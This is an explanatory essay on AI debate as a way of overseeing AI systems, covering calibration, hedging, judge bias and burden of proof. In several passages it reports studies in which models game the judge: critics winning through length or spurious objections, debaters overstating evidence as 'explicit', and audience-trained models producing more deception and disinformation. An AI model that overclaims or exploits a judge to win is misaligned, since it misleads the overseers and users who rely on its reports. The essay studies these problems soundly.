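A debater who is assigned a side can still choose how strongly to state each point. Suppose the expert has to argue for a single author and has found a rare word in both texts. She could claim that no other writer of the period used it, or that few did. Her opponent can refute the first claim by finding one other writer of the period who used the word, but that would barely weaken the second. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, which would make such qualification a rule rather than just an advantage.

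How much the qualification helps the expert depends on the payoff and on the chance that her opponent exposes an overstatement. In an invented example where she has the stronger side, the careful claim leaves the judge 65% confident in her side. The overstated claim raises that to 80% if it survives but leaves it at 40% if her opponent exposes it. If she has the weaker side, the judge's confidence in it is 45% after the careful claim, 60% after an overstatement that survives and 20% after one that is exposed. The table gives the chance of exposure above which the careful claim has the higher expected payoff.

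| What the debater receives | Stronger side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| A win if the judge ends above 50% | 0% | never |
| The judge's probability for its side | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| The logarithm of that probability | 30% | 26% |

Under a win-or-lose verdict, a debater with the stronger case does best to be careful, because it can already win that way, but one with the weaker case does best to overstate, because it is certain to lose if it describes its evidence accurately. The graded payoffs treat the two sides more evenly, but they also reward overstatement when the opponent is unlikely to expose it.

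Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a graded payoff of this kind in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small language model to debate the story questions, and each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side. They also tried the logarithm of that confidence, but debaters trained that way narrowly lost to debaters trained on the confidence itself. In a sample debate, two copies of the fully trained model argue about why a family in one story is travelling. One copy claims that the story "explicitly" gives a missionary purpose, and quotes a character who looks forward to having many babies. The other claims that the motive is "explicitly" financial, and quotes a grandfather boasting about money he once made. Neither quotation states a reason for the journey, and a careful debater on either side would have called its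 quotation a hint.

In that debate, each copy accused the other of misreading its quotation. But such accusations may not change many verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after one round, when neither side had answered the other, as after two. When they showed the judge two sets of speeches written independently, accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for real debates. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant effect from cutting three rounds to one. In the three pairs where a critic helped, Elasky and colleagues found that removing the later speeches left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged. These studies measured how often judges were right, which is only indirect evidence of how much an exposed exaggeration hurts a debater's chances of winning. The human judges at New York University usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, though.

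Even a skilled opponent can expose only some kinds of overstatement. The opponent can search for another text with the rare word, but will find nothing that contradicts "this word makes a single author 95% likely" when the evidence supports 70%. The opponent can argue that 95% is too high, but the expert can dispute that. Stating confidence for each point thus protects the careful debater on the small claims that the judge can check, but does little to protect them on the step from those claims to the answer.

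### When nothing the debaters say can be checked

Now suppose the judge can't check anything the debaters say. The debaters can make any claim without penalty, and they care only about the verdict. The experimenter has assigned "same author" to the expert and "different authors" to her opponent, and both have the same evidence. Under these conditions, the verdict cannot favour the true answer.

1. Fix the way the judge reacts to what she reads. Any pair of debating strategies then gives a definite probability that she rules "same author".
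2. Put these probabilities in a table, with a row for each of the expert's strategies and a column for each of her opponent's. Who really wrote the texts appears nowhere in the table. The debaters can make the same statements either way, and the judge reacts to them in the same way.
3. The game is zero-sum and the statements have a maximum length, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. There is a number v such that the expert can guarantee herself at least a probability v of winning, while her opponent can hold her to at most v. In every equilibrium she wins with probability v.
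4. The probability of the ruling "same author" is therefore v if one person wrote the texts, and also v if different people did.

If 70% of such pairs share an author, the judge is right with probability 0.7v + 0.3(1 − v), or 0.3 + 0.4v. This is at most 70%, when v is 1. She could do equally well by ruling "same author" every time without listening. If half of the pairs share an author, she is right half the time whatever v is.

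The same reasoning applies to stated credences. Suppose two experts are each assigned to argue for "same author", but one privately thinks it 70% likely and the other 30%. They face the same payoffs, so they have the same best strategies. Both will express whatever level of confidence the judge rewards, so she can't infer their actual credences from the ones they state.

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that can't be verified and don't themselves affect anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models one informed sender who advises a receiver, and shows that the advice becomes vaguer as their interests diverge, until it carries no information. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders who, like an assigned debater, have preferences that don't depend on the facts. Such a sender can still be believed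 if it is equally happy with the outcome of each message it might send. For example, a salesman who earns the same commission on two cars can credibly say which one suits the customer, but an assigned debater is like a salesman who earns commission on only one. Both papers model a single sender, so neither covers two opposed debaters. That extension rests on the minimax theorem, and the figures for the medieval texts illustrate it.

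The proof relies on the zero-sum payoff. With the logarithmic scores used at New York University, the game could have several equilibria with different results, and the debaters might happen to play one when the claim is true and another when it is false. They would have no incentive to do so, but the proof no longer rules it out. There is also an exception when the debaters hold different evidence. Suppose each privately knows one binary digit, and the texts share an author exactly when the digits match. If the judge asks for both digits and rules "same author" when they match, neither debater can gain by lying, because neither can guess the other's digit. The verdict is then always right. The exception disappears once either debater knows the answer or both have the same evidence.

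Letting the debaters choose their own answers weakens the result but does not reverse it. If they may agree, and the judge tosses a coin whenever they disagree, both can honestly say "different authors" when they believe it and lose nothing. This is an equilibrium, but they would also lose nothing by lying, so they have no incentive to stay honest. If the judge leans towards "same author" whenever they disagree, both will say "same author" regardless of what they believe.

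Present-day models may not fit the assumption that a debater loses nothing by arguing for an answer it doesn't believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, models persuaded the judge more often when they defended what they believed. However, a second model that compared the arguments directly rated the ones written against the debater's opinion as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers had trained their debaters to be honest assistants, which may handicap a debater assigned the wrong answer. Training that rewards debaters only for winning the judge's verdict would probably remove such handicaps over time.

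### What verifiable evidence restores

The proof fails if the truth changes what a debater can show. If quotations must appear in the story, the debater with the correct answer can often produce sentences that its opponent cannot match, so the table depends on which answer is correct. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) analysed senders who can withhold facts but cannot make them up. When the senders have opposed interests, every fact helps one of them, so between them they reveal everything relevant. Even a naive listener can then reach the decision that full information would support.

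Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim no matter how the model answers. In their example, a conference organizer wants to know whether a schedule has conflicts. If the schedule must meet twenty requirements and the organizer checks one at random against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails at least 5% of the time. A question that only asks the model to clarify does not count, because the model can answer fluently whether or not the schedule works.

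Checks of this kind can settle much of the debate about the medieval texts. The debater for "same author" shows the shared vocabulary, the debater for "different authors" shows where the dialects differ, and the judge confirms both. If the debaters present all the evidence and she weighs it well, she arrives at 70%. Her verdict now depends on the evidence, which it didn't when she couldn't check their claims. But who wrote the texts still affects her verdict only through that evidence, because neither debater can show her anything more.

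### Leaving the uncertainty to the judge

The strongest argument for assigning sides is that the judge can give the calibrated answer that neither debater gave, such as 70% after hearing two one-sided cases. Similarly, barristers aren't expected to say how likely their clients are to be guilty, and a court can still reach a sensible view from their one-sided arguments.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason to assign each debater an answer. Finding evidence takes effort, and the person paying for it may see only the final decision. A neutral investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the decision where it started, just as if he had found nothing, so it is hard to reward him for his work. Two advocates, each paid when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search. By this argument, the expert's overclaiming in a debate does little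 harm if it makes her look harder for shared vocabulary, as long as the judge discounts her tone and still weighs her evidence.

Judges seem better calibrated with two advocates than with one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the average gap between a judge's final confidence and her accuracy was 0.11 in debates between people and 0.17 in consultancies with people. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also reports that human judges were better calibrated in debate, and that their remaining judgments were more accurate whatever the confidence cutoff for discarding judgments. A user could therefore keep only the confident verdicts.

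However, the New York University judges were overconfident when they were most certain. After debates between people, answers to which they assigned a probability of 95% or more were correct 88% of the time. Below 90%, the judges tended to be too cautious. The experimenters hoped that asking judges for probabilities would let debate "fail gracefully" on questions it could not resolve, but an overconfident judge treats the debaters' exaggerated claims as certain. The experimenters acknowledge that their approach requires good calibration and that judges struggled with this at high confidence.

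Training can make a model a better-calibrated judge. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when they asked it for a probability. They trained it on human judgments of 1,611 debates and consultancies, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to each debater's name rather than by a number it wrote. They describe the resulting calibration as near ideal. Training debaters against this judge then raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the debaters' only reward was the judge's confidence and they were never told which answer was correct.

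Even with newer models, debate still depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after debates. In one analysis, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. If a debate makes a judge less accurate, the judge's probability is an unreliable way to represent the uncertainty.

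Good calibration alone does not show that the debate helped. Suppose each debater receives the probability that the judge gives to its side. These payoffs always add up to one, so the proof about costless talk applies again, and the judge's average probability for "same author" must be equal in true and false cases. A calibrated judge can satisfy this only by giving every pair the same probability. If she correctly said 90% for half of the pairs and 50% for the rest, pairs that share an author would receive 76% on average and other pairs 57%. The proof rules out such a gap, so she has to say 70% every time. She would be perfectly calibrated, but she could have given the same answer before the debate.

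Something similar happened at New York University when GPT-4, a model from 2023, debated. Across all turns, judges had their lowest calibration error in these debates, but largely because their confidence so often stayed between 50% and 60%. A round of debate gave the judge an average of 0.09 bits of information about the answer when people debated and 0.00 when the AI did. In the AI debates, the judges' average score was −1.20, worse than the −1 they would have received for judging the answers 50–50 at the start and stopping there.

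Assigning sides also leaves it unclear what a user would consult for an answer after training. A debater in the 2018 design can give its opening answer, but one trained on both sides learns to argue for either. When Arnesen and colleagues asked their debater, before its final stage of training, which side it would rather defend, it picked the correct one 66% of the time, though they had never trained it to choose. The judge was correct 77% of the time after reading debates, but anyone who wants the judge's probability has to run a debate and have it judged each time. For future training, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* proposes that the debater generate its own answer and then defend it, which brings back the question of whether it would be penalized for answering "70%".

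Nobody can measure the judge's calibration on uncheckable questions either. Researchers could train her on pairs of texts whose authors are on record, but what she learned would depend on what the debaters knew about those pairs. If they knew the authors, as the story debaters knew the plots, she might learn that the more convincing side is right 84% of the time. She would then report 84% for two texts whose authors nobody knows, even if the evidence supported only 70%.

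## How judges and models treat stated uncertainty

A rule that ranks debaters by how closely their stated confidence matches a known answer directly penalizes honest hedging. In most debates, though, a judge picks the winner, and no rule makes her favour the debater who states higher confidence. Honest hedging then hurts a debater's chances only if the judge prefers confident speakers, and that preference changes what debaters say only if they respond to it. Psychologists have tested how people react to confident speakers, and AI researchers have run similar tests on the models that often replace human judges, but few experiments show how debaters respond to a judge's preference for confidence.

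### Confident advisers and mistaken witnesses

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In the last two, the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were, and in the third it also affected how many correct calls the students thought the advisers had made. Price and Stone call this a *confidence heuristic*, the rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

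The heuristic works well when all the advisers are calibrated. Someone who can honestly say 95% about a stock knows more than someone who can only say 70%. But a debater can get the same benefit by saying 95% without knowing more. Picking thoughtful judges may not solve this, because the third experiment suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser.

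Learning about a mistake can reverse people's preference for a confident witness. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which college students judged testimony about a car accident. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the students at first found a confident witness more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the students found the unconfident witness more credible.

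MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two experiments that were closer to a debate, in which participants chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. MacCoun and colleagues conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of being right when they have no other information. Once people have evidence of how well a witness's confidence matches her accuracy, they use that instead.

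The reversal can therefore occur only if somebody can check the claim. Suppose the expert says she is certain that one person wrote both medieval texts. If she is wrong, nothing in the debate will reveal it. The judge never gets the kind of information that turned the students against the confident witness, so the judge relies on the confidence heuristic.

The judge may still catch the expert in a smaller mistake, such as a false claim that a rare word occurs nowhere else. In the car accident study, a mistake that wasn't about the accident still hurt the confident witness's credibility. But an experimenter wrote that witness's testimony, whereas a debater can learn which of its claims the judge can check. It then does best to hedge carefully on those claims, build a reputation for calibration, and overclaim about who wrote the texts.

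People can learn how reliable a speaker's hedges are if they find out after each answer whether the speaker was right. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested this with a trivia game in which an imaginary AI called Marvin answered questions about obscure capital cities. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they looked the answer up instead. Each version of the game had 25 participants.

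In the version without feedback, participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain or made plain statements such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it hedged. A debater can therefore get the benefit of sounding certain just by leaving out the hedge.

In another version, participants received feedback for 50 rounds, and Marvin hedged only when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, participants relied on 99% of its confident answers and nearly 1% of its hedged ones. Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, so these figures may overstate how well the average person would do.

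When Marvin sounded sure of five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, participants chose correctly in only 86% of the later rounds, even though its confidence was accurate by then. When it had instead hedged on five right answers, their accuracy recovered to 98%. Participants who had seen it overclaim also relied on its hedged answers more often (9% of the time, compared with 3% without feedback), although every hedged answer was wrong.

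An opponent can protect the judge from being misled by a confident speaker, even if nobody reveals the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measured this with the Brier score, which is one minus the average quadratic score, so lower is better. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Human judges improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after hearing from a single consultant. One likely reason is that a confident tone can't help a judge choose between two debaters who both have it. The judge's improvement doesn't help a debater who hedges while its opponent doesn't.

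### Model judges mark down hedged answers

Experimenters often use a language model as the judge, because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests whether such judges mark down correct answers for containing phrases like "I'm not sure, but". The researchers used GPT-4o to add common expressions of certainty or doubt to existing answers, and people checked that the result read naturally. They then ran two tests on five models:

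- In 2,000 cases, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and one response, and had to say whether the response was correct.
- In 823 cases, the judge saw an instruction with one correct and one incorrect response, and had to pick the correct one.

The table shows how often the judges recognized a correct response. The single responses are 844 correct ones that GPT-4 wrote. In the last column, the correct response is hedged and the incorrect one is a plain statement.

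| Judge | Single response, plain | Single response, hedged | Pair, both plain | Pair, only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Judging pairs of responses is closer to judging a debate than judging single responses is. All five judges picked the correct response less often when only that response was hedged, and Llama-3-8B did worse than chance. Larger models were generally less affected, but GPT-4o still rejected many hedged single responses even though it had the reference answer. GPT-4-turbo, by contrast, accepted slightly more single responses when they were hedged. Changing the judges' instructions reduced the bias somewhat but did not remove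 it.

Judges may have had reason to reject some of the hedged responses. One response in the test opens with "cannot provide a definitive answer" and then gives one, which a strict judge could reasonably treat as declining to answer. This explains less of the result for pairs, where the judge had to choose between the hedged response and a wrong one.

In another test, Llama-3-70B compared responses from GPT-4o with responses from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo and preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses without changing their content, that share fell to 22.8%.

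People did not show this bias when they had the reference answer. Nine human judges, in three groups, each marked 100 responses. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain and emphatic responses and 87.0% on hedged ones. This fits MacCoun and colleagues' explanation, because someone with a reference answer doesn't need confidence as a clue. It is weak evidence of how people would judge a debate over the two medieval texts, which has no reference answer.

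Training often relies on a *reward model*, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Zhou and colleagues tested one from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on 183 questions about capital cities, using answers with openings such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. A debater scored by this model would do best to state its answer plainly, and Marvin's users would have taken a plain answer as certain.

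Zhou and colleagues trace the penalty for hedging to the human preferences used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. That gap is small, and the hedged texts may also have been worse in other ways, since their content varied too. The reward model's scores are stronger evidence because only the opening words changed in that test.

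Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and one that led a major ranking of reward models. On general knowledge, reasoning and maths questions, the paper compared answers phrased with "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%.

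Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model would rank a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. That order alone does not make honest hedging pay. Suppose a debater has credence p in its answer. Hedging loses some reward if the answer is right and gains some if it is wrong, so it pays only if

(1 − p) × gain when wrong > p × loss when right.

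If a debater is 70% confident in its answer, hedging raises its expected reward only if the gain from hedging when wrong is more than 2.3 times the loss from hedging when right. The five reward models tended to penalize hedges on wrong answers as well as right ones, so there was no gain. A debater maximizing these rewards would therefore never hedge, however unsure it was.

The bias may be fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared reward models' internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then subtracted the typical difference from that activity before each model computed its score. Afterwards, each model preferred direct answers on questions where it had originally ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers where it had ranked them wrongly. The correction doesn't require knowing which answers are true, so a developer could also apply it to a judge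 of uncheckable claims. But nobody could then confirm that the judge was rewarding hedges where they were warranted.

These tests used verbal hedges rather than probabilities such as 70%, and the judges never heard an opponent attack an answer for being too confident. The tests show that a debater may lose credit for saying "I'm not sure", but not how a model judge would treat a well-argued 70%.

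### How sure debaters are of winning

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on debaters' own confidence. From February to May 2025, Prasad and Nguyen ran debates between ten models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models argued assigned sides of six motions, such as whether US governors should face recall elections. Most of the motions were adapted from school debating championships.

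Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. Each model wrote its speech without seeing its opponent's speech for that round. After each speech, the model stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained its reasoning privately. Prasad and Nguyen told the models to think of the number as a bet in dollars.

Each of the four conditions had 60 debates. The table shows the average stated chance of winning after each speech, and how often both debaters finished above 75%.

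| Condition | Opening | Rebuttal | Final | Both above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Against a copy, told the odds are 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Against a copy, with bets shown to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Prasad and Nguyen could detect overconfidence without knowing who won. Exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated debaters' stated chances of winning should average 50% over many debates. By the end of the debates, the average was 33 points too high when different models debated each other and 25 points too high when a model debated a copy of itself. Even when models were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their stated chances rose to 57%.

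Both debaters could occasionally have had good reason to be more than 75% sure of winning, because each model had read its own latest speech but not its opponent's. The paper goes a little too far in calling it logically impossible for both to be this confident. The debaters' average confidence is better evidence of miscalibration, because private information cannot raise it above 50% if they are calibrated.

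The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Against other models, the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 rose from 67.5% to 88.3%, while that of Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at about 65%. Among models told the odds, the opening average was exactly 50%, but o3-mini gave 50% every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36% and GPT-4o mini 57%. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that reasoning models, larger models or models with better test scores were less overconfident. They also cite a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep, in which US college debaters estimated their chance of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models'.

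Showing the bets to both debaters tests whether the models were bluffing. Bluffing should make public bets higher than private ones, but the opening averages were almost the same, at 63.5% and 64.1%. Where a model's private reasoning included a number, the bet disagreed with it 20.4% of the time in public and 17.6% in private debates between copies. The higher public figure is weak evidence of bluffing. A model also had little to gain from bluffing, since its bet was shown to the opponent and not to a judge. For this condition, the paper's main text says the models were not told the odds outright, but the prompt in its appendix tells them they have a 50% chance.

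The speech instructions may account for some of the rise. The rebuttal format required sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win", and the final speech had to give a clear reason to vote for the debater's side. The models therefore stated their chances just after following instructions to write that they were winning. In a separate test, Prasad and Nguyen told models to also consider why their opponent might win, and average confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. Telling models that they faced a highly skilled debater, when the opponent was really a copy of themselves, reduced the rise to 6.7 points.

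The experiment measured the models' confidence that they would win, which can differ from their confidence in the answer. An expert who is 70% confident of common authorship may rightly think she has a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, or a 90% chance before a judge who agrees with her. Prasad and Nguyen could not have tested whether the models were calibrated about the truth, because the motions were policy proposals with no recorded right answer. The sample was also small, with only six motions.

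Prasad and Nguyen also had no reliable record of who won. They tried a jury of six AI judges, but the judges agreed unanimously in only 38.3% of debates, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7%. Prasad and Nguyen instead based their main findings on the debaters' stated chances of winning.

The models had not been trained to debate and were not rewarded for winning or for accurate bets. The results show how overconfident some early-2025 models were before debate training, but not whether a win-or-lose verdict makes debaters overconfident. Training that scored the bets would penalize this overconfidence. Under the quadratic score, a debater that wins half the time but puts its chance of winning at 83% averages 0.11 points less than if it had put it at 50%.

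### What debate training might do to calibration

No published experiment seems to have trained debaters on a win-or-lose reward and compared their calibration before and after. The overview of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* lists three recent studies that trained debaters, and their main results concern accuracy and whether debaters learn to exploit the judge. Arnesen and colleagues measured the calibration of their judge, not their debaters.

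The largest of these studies shows that debaters can learn a judge's biases. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both a generator, Alice, who solved a maths problem, and a critic, Bob, who argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining fraction.

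In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. If training can teach a model to exploit a judge's preference for length, it can probably teach it to exploit a preference for certainty too. A word limit would not prevent that, because sounding certain takes no extra words. A tight limit may even discourage hedging, since Kenton and colleagues found that it left the critic less room for nuance.

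With the limit in place, debate training improved the generator. It solved 74.7% of new problems at its best, compared with 72.6% after training with the same judge but no critic and 77.3% after training on the correct answers. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. But the judge ruled only on whether Alice's final answer was correct, so she gained nothing by admitting that she was 70% sure of it. The study therefore shows that debate training can make answers more accurate, but it doesn't show how the training affects stated confidence.

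Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solutions improved but the critic learned to win by raising spurious objections. Reporting errors that don't exist is overclaiming, but only a record of the critic's beliefs would show whether it did so knowingly.

Training on human preferences changes how models express confidence, even without a debate. Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families at different stages of training. Before this training, the models expressed doubt more often than certainty, and afterwards they expressed certainty more often. Across nine publicly available models, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong. The models date from 2023 or earlier, but the shift is in the direction one would expect from rewards that penalize hedging.

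Competition for an audience has also made models less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. El and Zou did not measure calibration, and their models did not debate against an opponent before a judge.

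Some multi-agent training rewards more than the final answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), models discuss a question together rather than compete, and the training reward weights correctness at 10 and confidence at 3. At one point the models stopped responding to each other's reasoning and confidence and gave only their final answers, so the researchers added a check to keep the discussion going. This kind of reward requires questions with known answers, and the study doesn't show what competing for a judge's approval would do.

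An experiment could fill the gap with questions that have recorded answers but are hard enough to leave the debaters unsure. Difficult maths problems would do, as would pairs of texts whose authorship is on record but hidden from the debaters. Each debater would choose its own answer and state its own probability. The researchers would start from one model and train separate copies with different rewards:

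- the judge's win-or-lose verdict,
- a scored margin based on the recorded answer,
- the same amount of training on correct answers without an opponent.

Before and after training, researchers would record the probability that each copy states to the judge and the probability it gives in private, when nothing depends on its answer. They could also ask each question many times and roughly check the private probability against how often the copy gives the same answer. These measurements would distinguish a debater that still believes 70% but says 99% from one that has come to believe 99%. Users could still get a useful probability from the first debater by asking it outside the debate, but training would have destroyed that information in the second.

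The researchers should also vary whether the judge can discover errors. For half the questions, the judge would see the recorded answer before ruling, and the debaters would know this in advance. If exposure deters overclaiming as it did for the witnesses, debaters should hedge more on those questions than on the others. Replacing the judge with one corrected for its bias against hedges would show how much of the overclaiming comes from that bias.

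A few hundred test questions would be enough to detect a large change. If a debater states 90% confidence in each of 400 separate claims and is right about 80% of them, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Training would cost more than testing, because two runs with the same settings can end up with different habits, so each reward would need several trained copies.

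## Whether a debater can win by arguing that nobody knows

A judge who marks down "I'm not sure" may still accept a good argument that nobody can be sure. Irving and colleagues relied on this in 2018 for questions too hard for debate, either because the debaters don't know the answer or because the argument would take too long. They would instruct the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance only if the debater also successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, because otherwise a debater could win every debate by saying "I don't know".

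In the vacation debate, Alice could argue that nobody can say with confidence whether Bali or Alaska is better, because they are too different to compare. She would try to answer each advantage of Bali with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds impossible to weigh against it. To defeat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali for which she has no such answer.

### Proving ignorance by playing for time

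Suppose the question is who wins a long board game if both sides play perfectly, and the debate has room for only 100 moves.

1. Alice says that the game will go on too long to settle in 100 moves.
2. The debaters play it. Bob tries to win quickly and Alice tries to delay her loss.
3. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question, so Alice's claim fails.
4. If the game is still going after 100 moves, Alice has shown that the result depends on moves the debate cannot reach.

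Alice's delaying is evidence here, though it would be a fault in most debates, and the judge only has to count moves. The strength of that evidence depends on Bob's skill, because a weak player might fail to finish a game that a stronger one would win in 60 moves.

Irving and colleagues also draw two small games to show when such a proof is possible. Each game ends in a score, which one player tries to raise and the other tries to lower. The debaters disagree about whether perfect play leads to a score of at most 4. The debaters can play only two moves, but some lines of play take three to finish.

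- In one game, the player who wants a low score can reach a 4 or a 2 within two moves, whatever the other player does. This proves that the score is at most 4. Longer lines of play exist but don't affect the result, so nobody can prove ignorance.
- In the other game, perfect play leads to a score of 5, but only along a three-move line. The player who wants a high score heads for that line, and the opponent can avoid it only by ending the game at 10, which is even worse for the opponent. The game is therefore unfinished after two moves, which proves that a two-move debate cannot settle the question.

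These proofs work because the rules fix every legal move and final score. They also concern only the length of the debate, since a third move would settle the second game. More rounds would not reveal who wrote the two medieval texts, and historical argument has no list of legal moves for a debater to exhaust.

Outside such games, a dishonest debater can attack a good answer by arguing that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues discuss this for simulations that involve chance. If one debater presents a plausible course of events, the other can present an equally plausible one that would lead to a different decision. This may show that such examples can't settle the question, but it may also discredit a reasonable forecast. In the authorship debate, the expert's rival could describe two monks who learned the same unusual vocabulary from one teacher. He could tell that story whether the evidence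 made a single author 55% or 99% likely.

### How much evidence a definite answer needs

Irving and colleagues concede that their rule has to strike a balance, because debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Suppose the judge weighs the evidence well and concludes there is a 70% chance that the medieval texts have the same author. "Same author" then beats "nobody can tell" if she requires 60% for a definite answer, but loses if she requires 80%.

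Whichever answer wins, a user would learn only whether the probability is above or below the judge's threshold, not that it is 70%. "Nobody can tell" also understates what the expert knows, because she would bet on a single author at even odds.

When the bar is too high, debaters keep winning with "nobody can tell", so the mistake is easy to notice. Irving and colleagues admit that a bar set too low is harder to notice. Users see a series of definite answers, and the verdicts don't show that some of the debaters who gave them should have admitted ignorance, because their opponents could not win by pointing this out.

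A judge's overconfidence can sometimes be detected. Kovařík and Carey describe a question that amounts to asking whether an odd number of hidden switches are on. The debaters can see all the switches and reveal them one at a time. The judge believes that any switch she hasn't seen is probably off, so she is confident of her answer at every stage. But her answer flips whenever a debater reveals another switch that is on, and whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest comparing the results when the debaters speak in the opposite order. If the order makes a large difference, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points to see whether it is still changing at the end. Neither check would detect a judge who firmly believes "same author" throughout when the evidence justifies only 70% confidence.

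Researchers could also plant questions they know the debaters can't answer. In a debate about a story, for example, they could remove the pages containing the answer before giving the story to either debater. Any definite answer that wins would then count as a failure. The failure rate would apply to real questions only if the debaters could not recognize the planted ones.

### Who has to prove what

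Suppose the expert answers "nobody can tell", her rival answers "same author", and the judge can't check anything they say. The rival can't prove that one person wrote both texts, and the expert can't prove that no argument would ever settle the question. The verdict then depends only on the *burden of proof*, the rule for who loses when neither side has proved its case.

| Judge's rule | Winner | What training encourages |
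|---|---|---|
| A definite answer stands until someone refutes it | "Same author" | A definite answer, however weak the evidence |
| A definite answer fails until someone supports it | "Nobody can tell" | "Nobody can tell", however much the debaters know |

In both rows, the outcome doesn't depend on who wrote the texts. It would also have been the same if the rival had answered "different authors".

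In their 2019 rules, Barnes and colleagues had the judge assume that a debater's argument was correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. They soon worried about arguments too large for either debater to check, and under a later protocol, a debater who offers such an argument loses.

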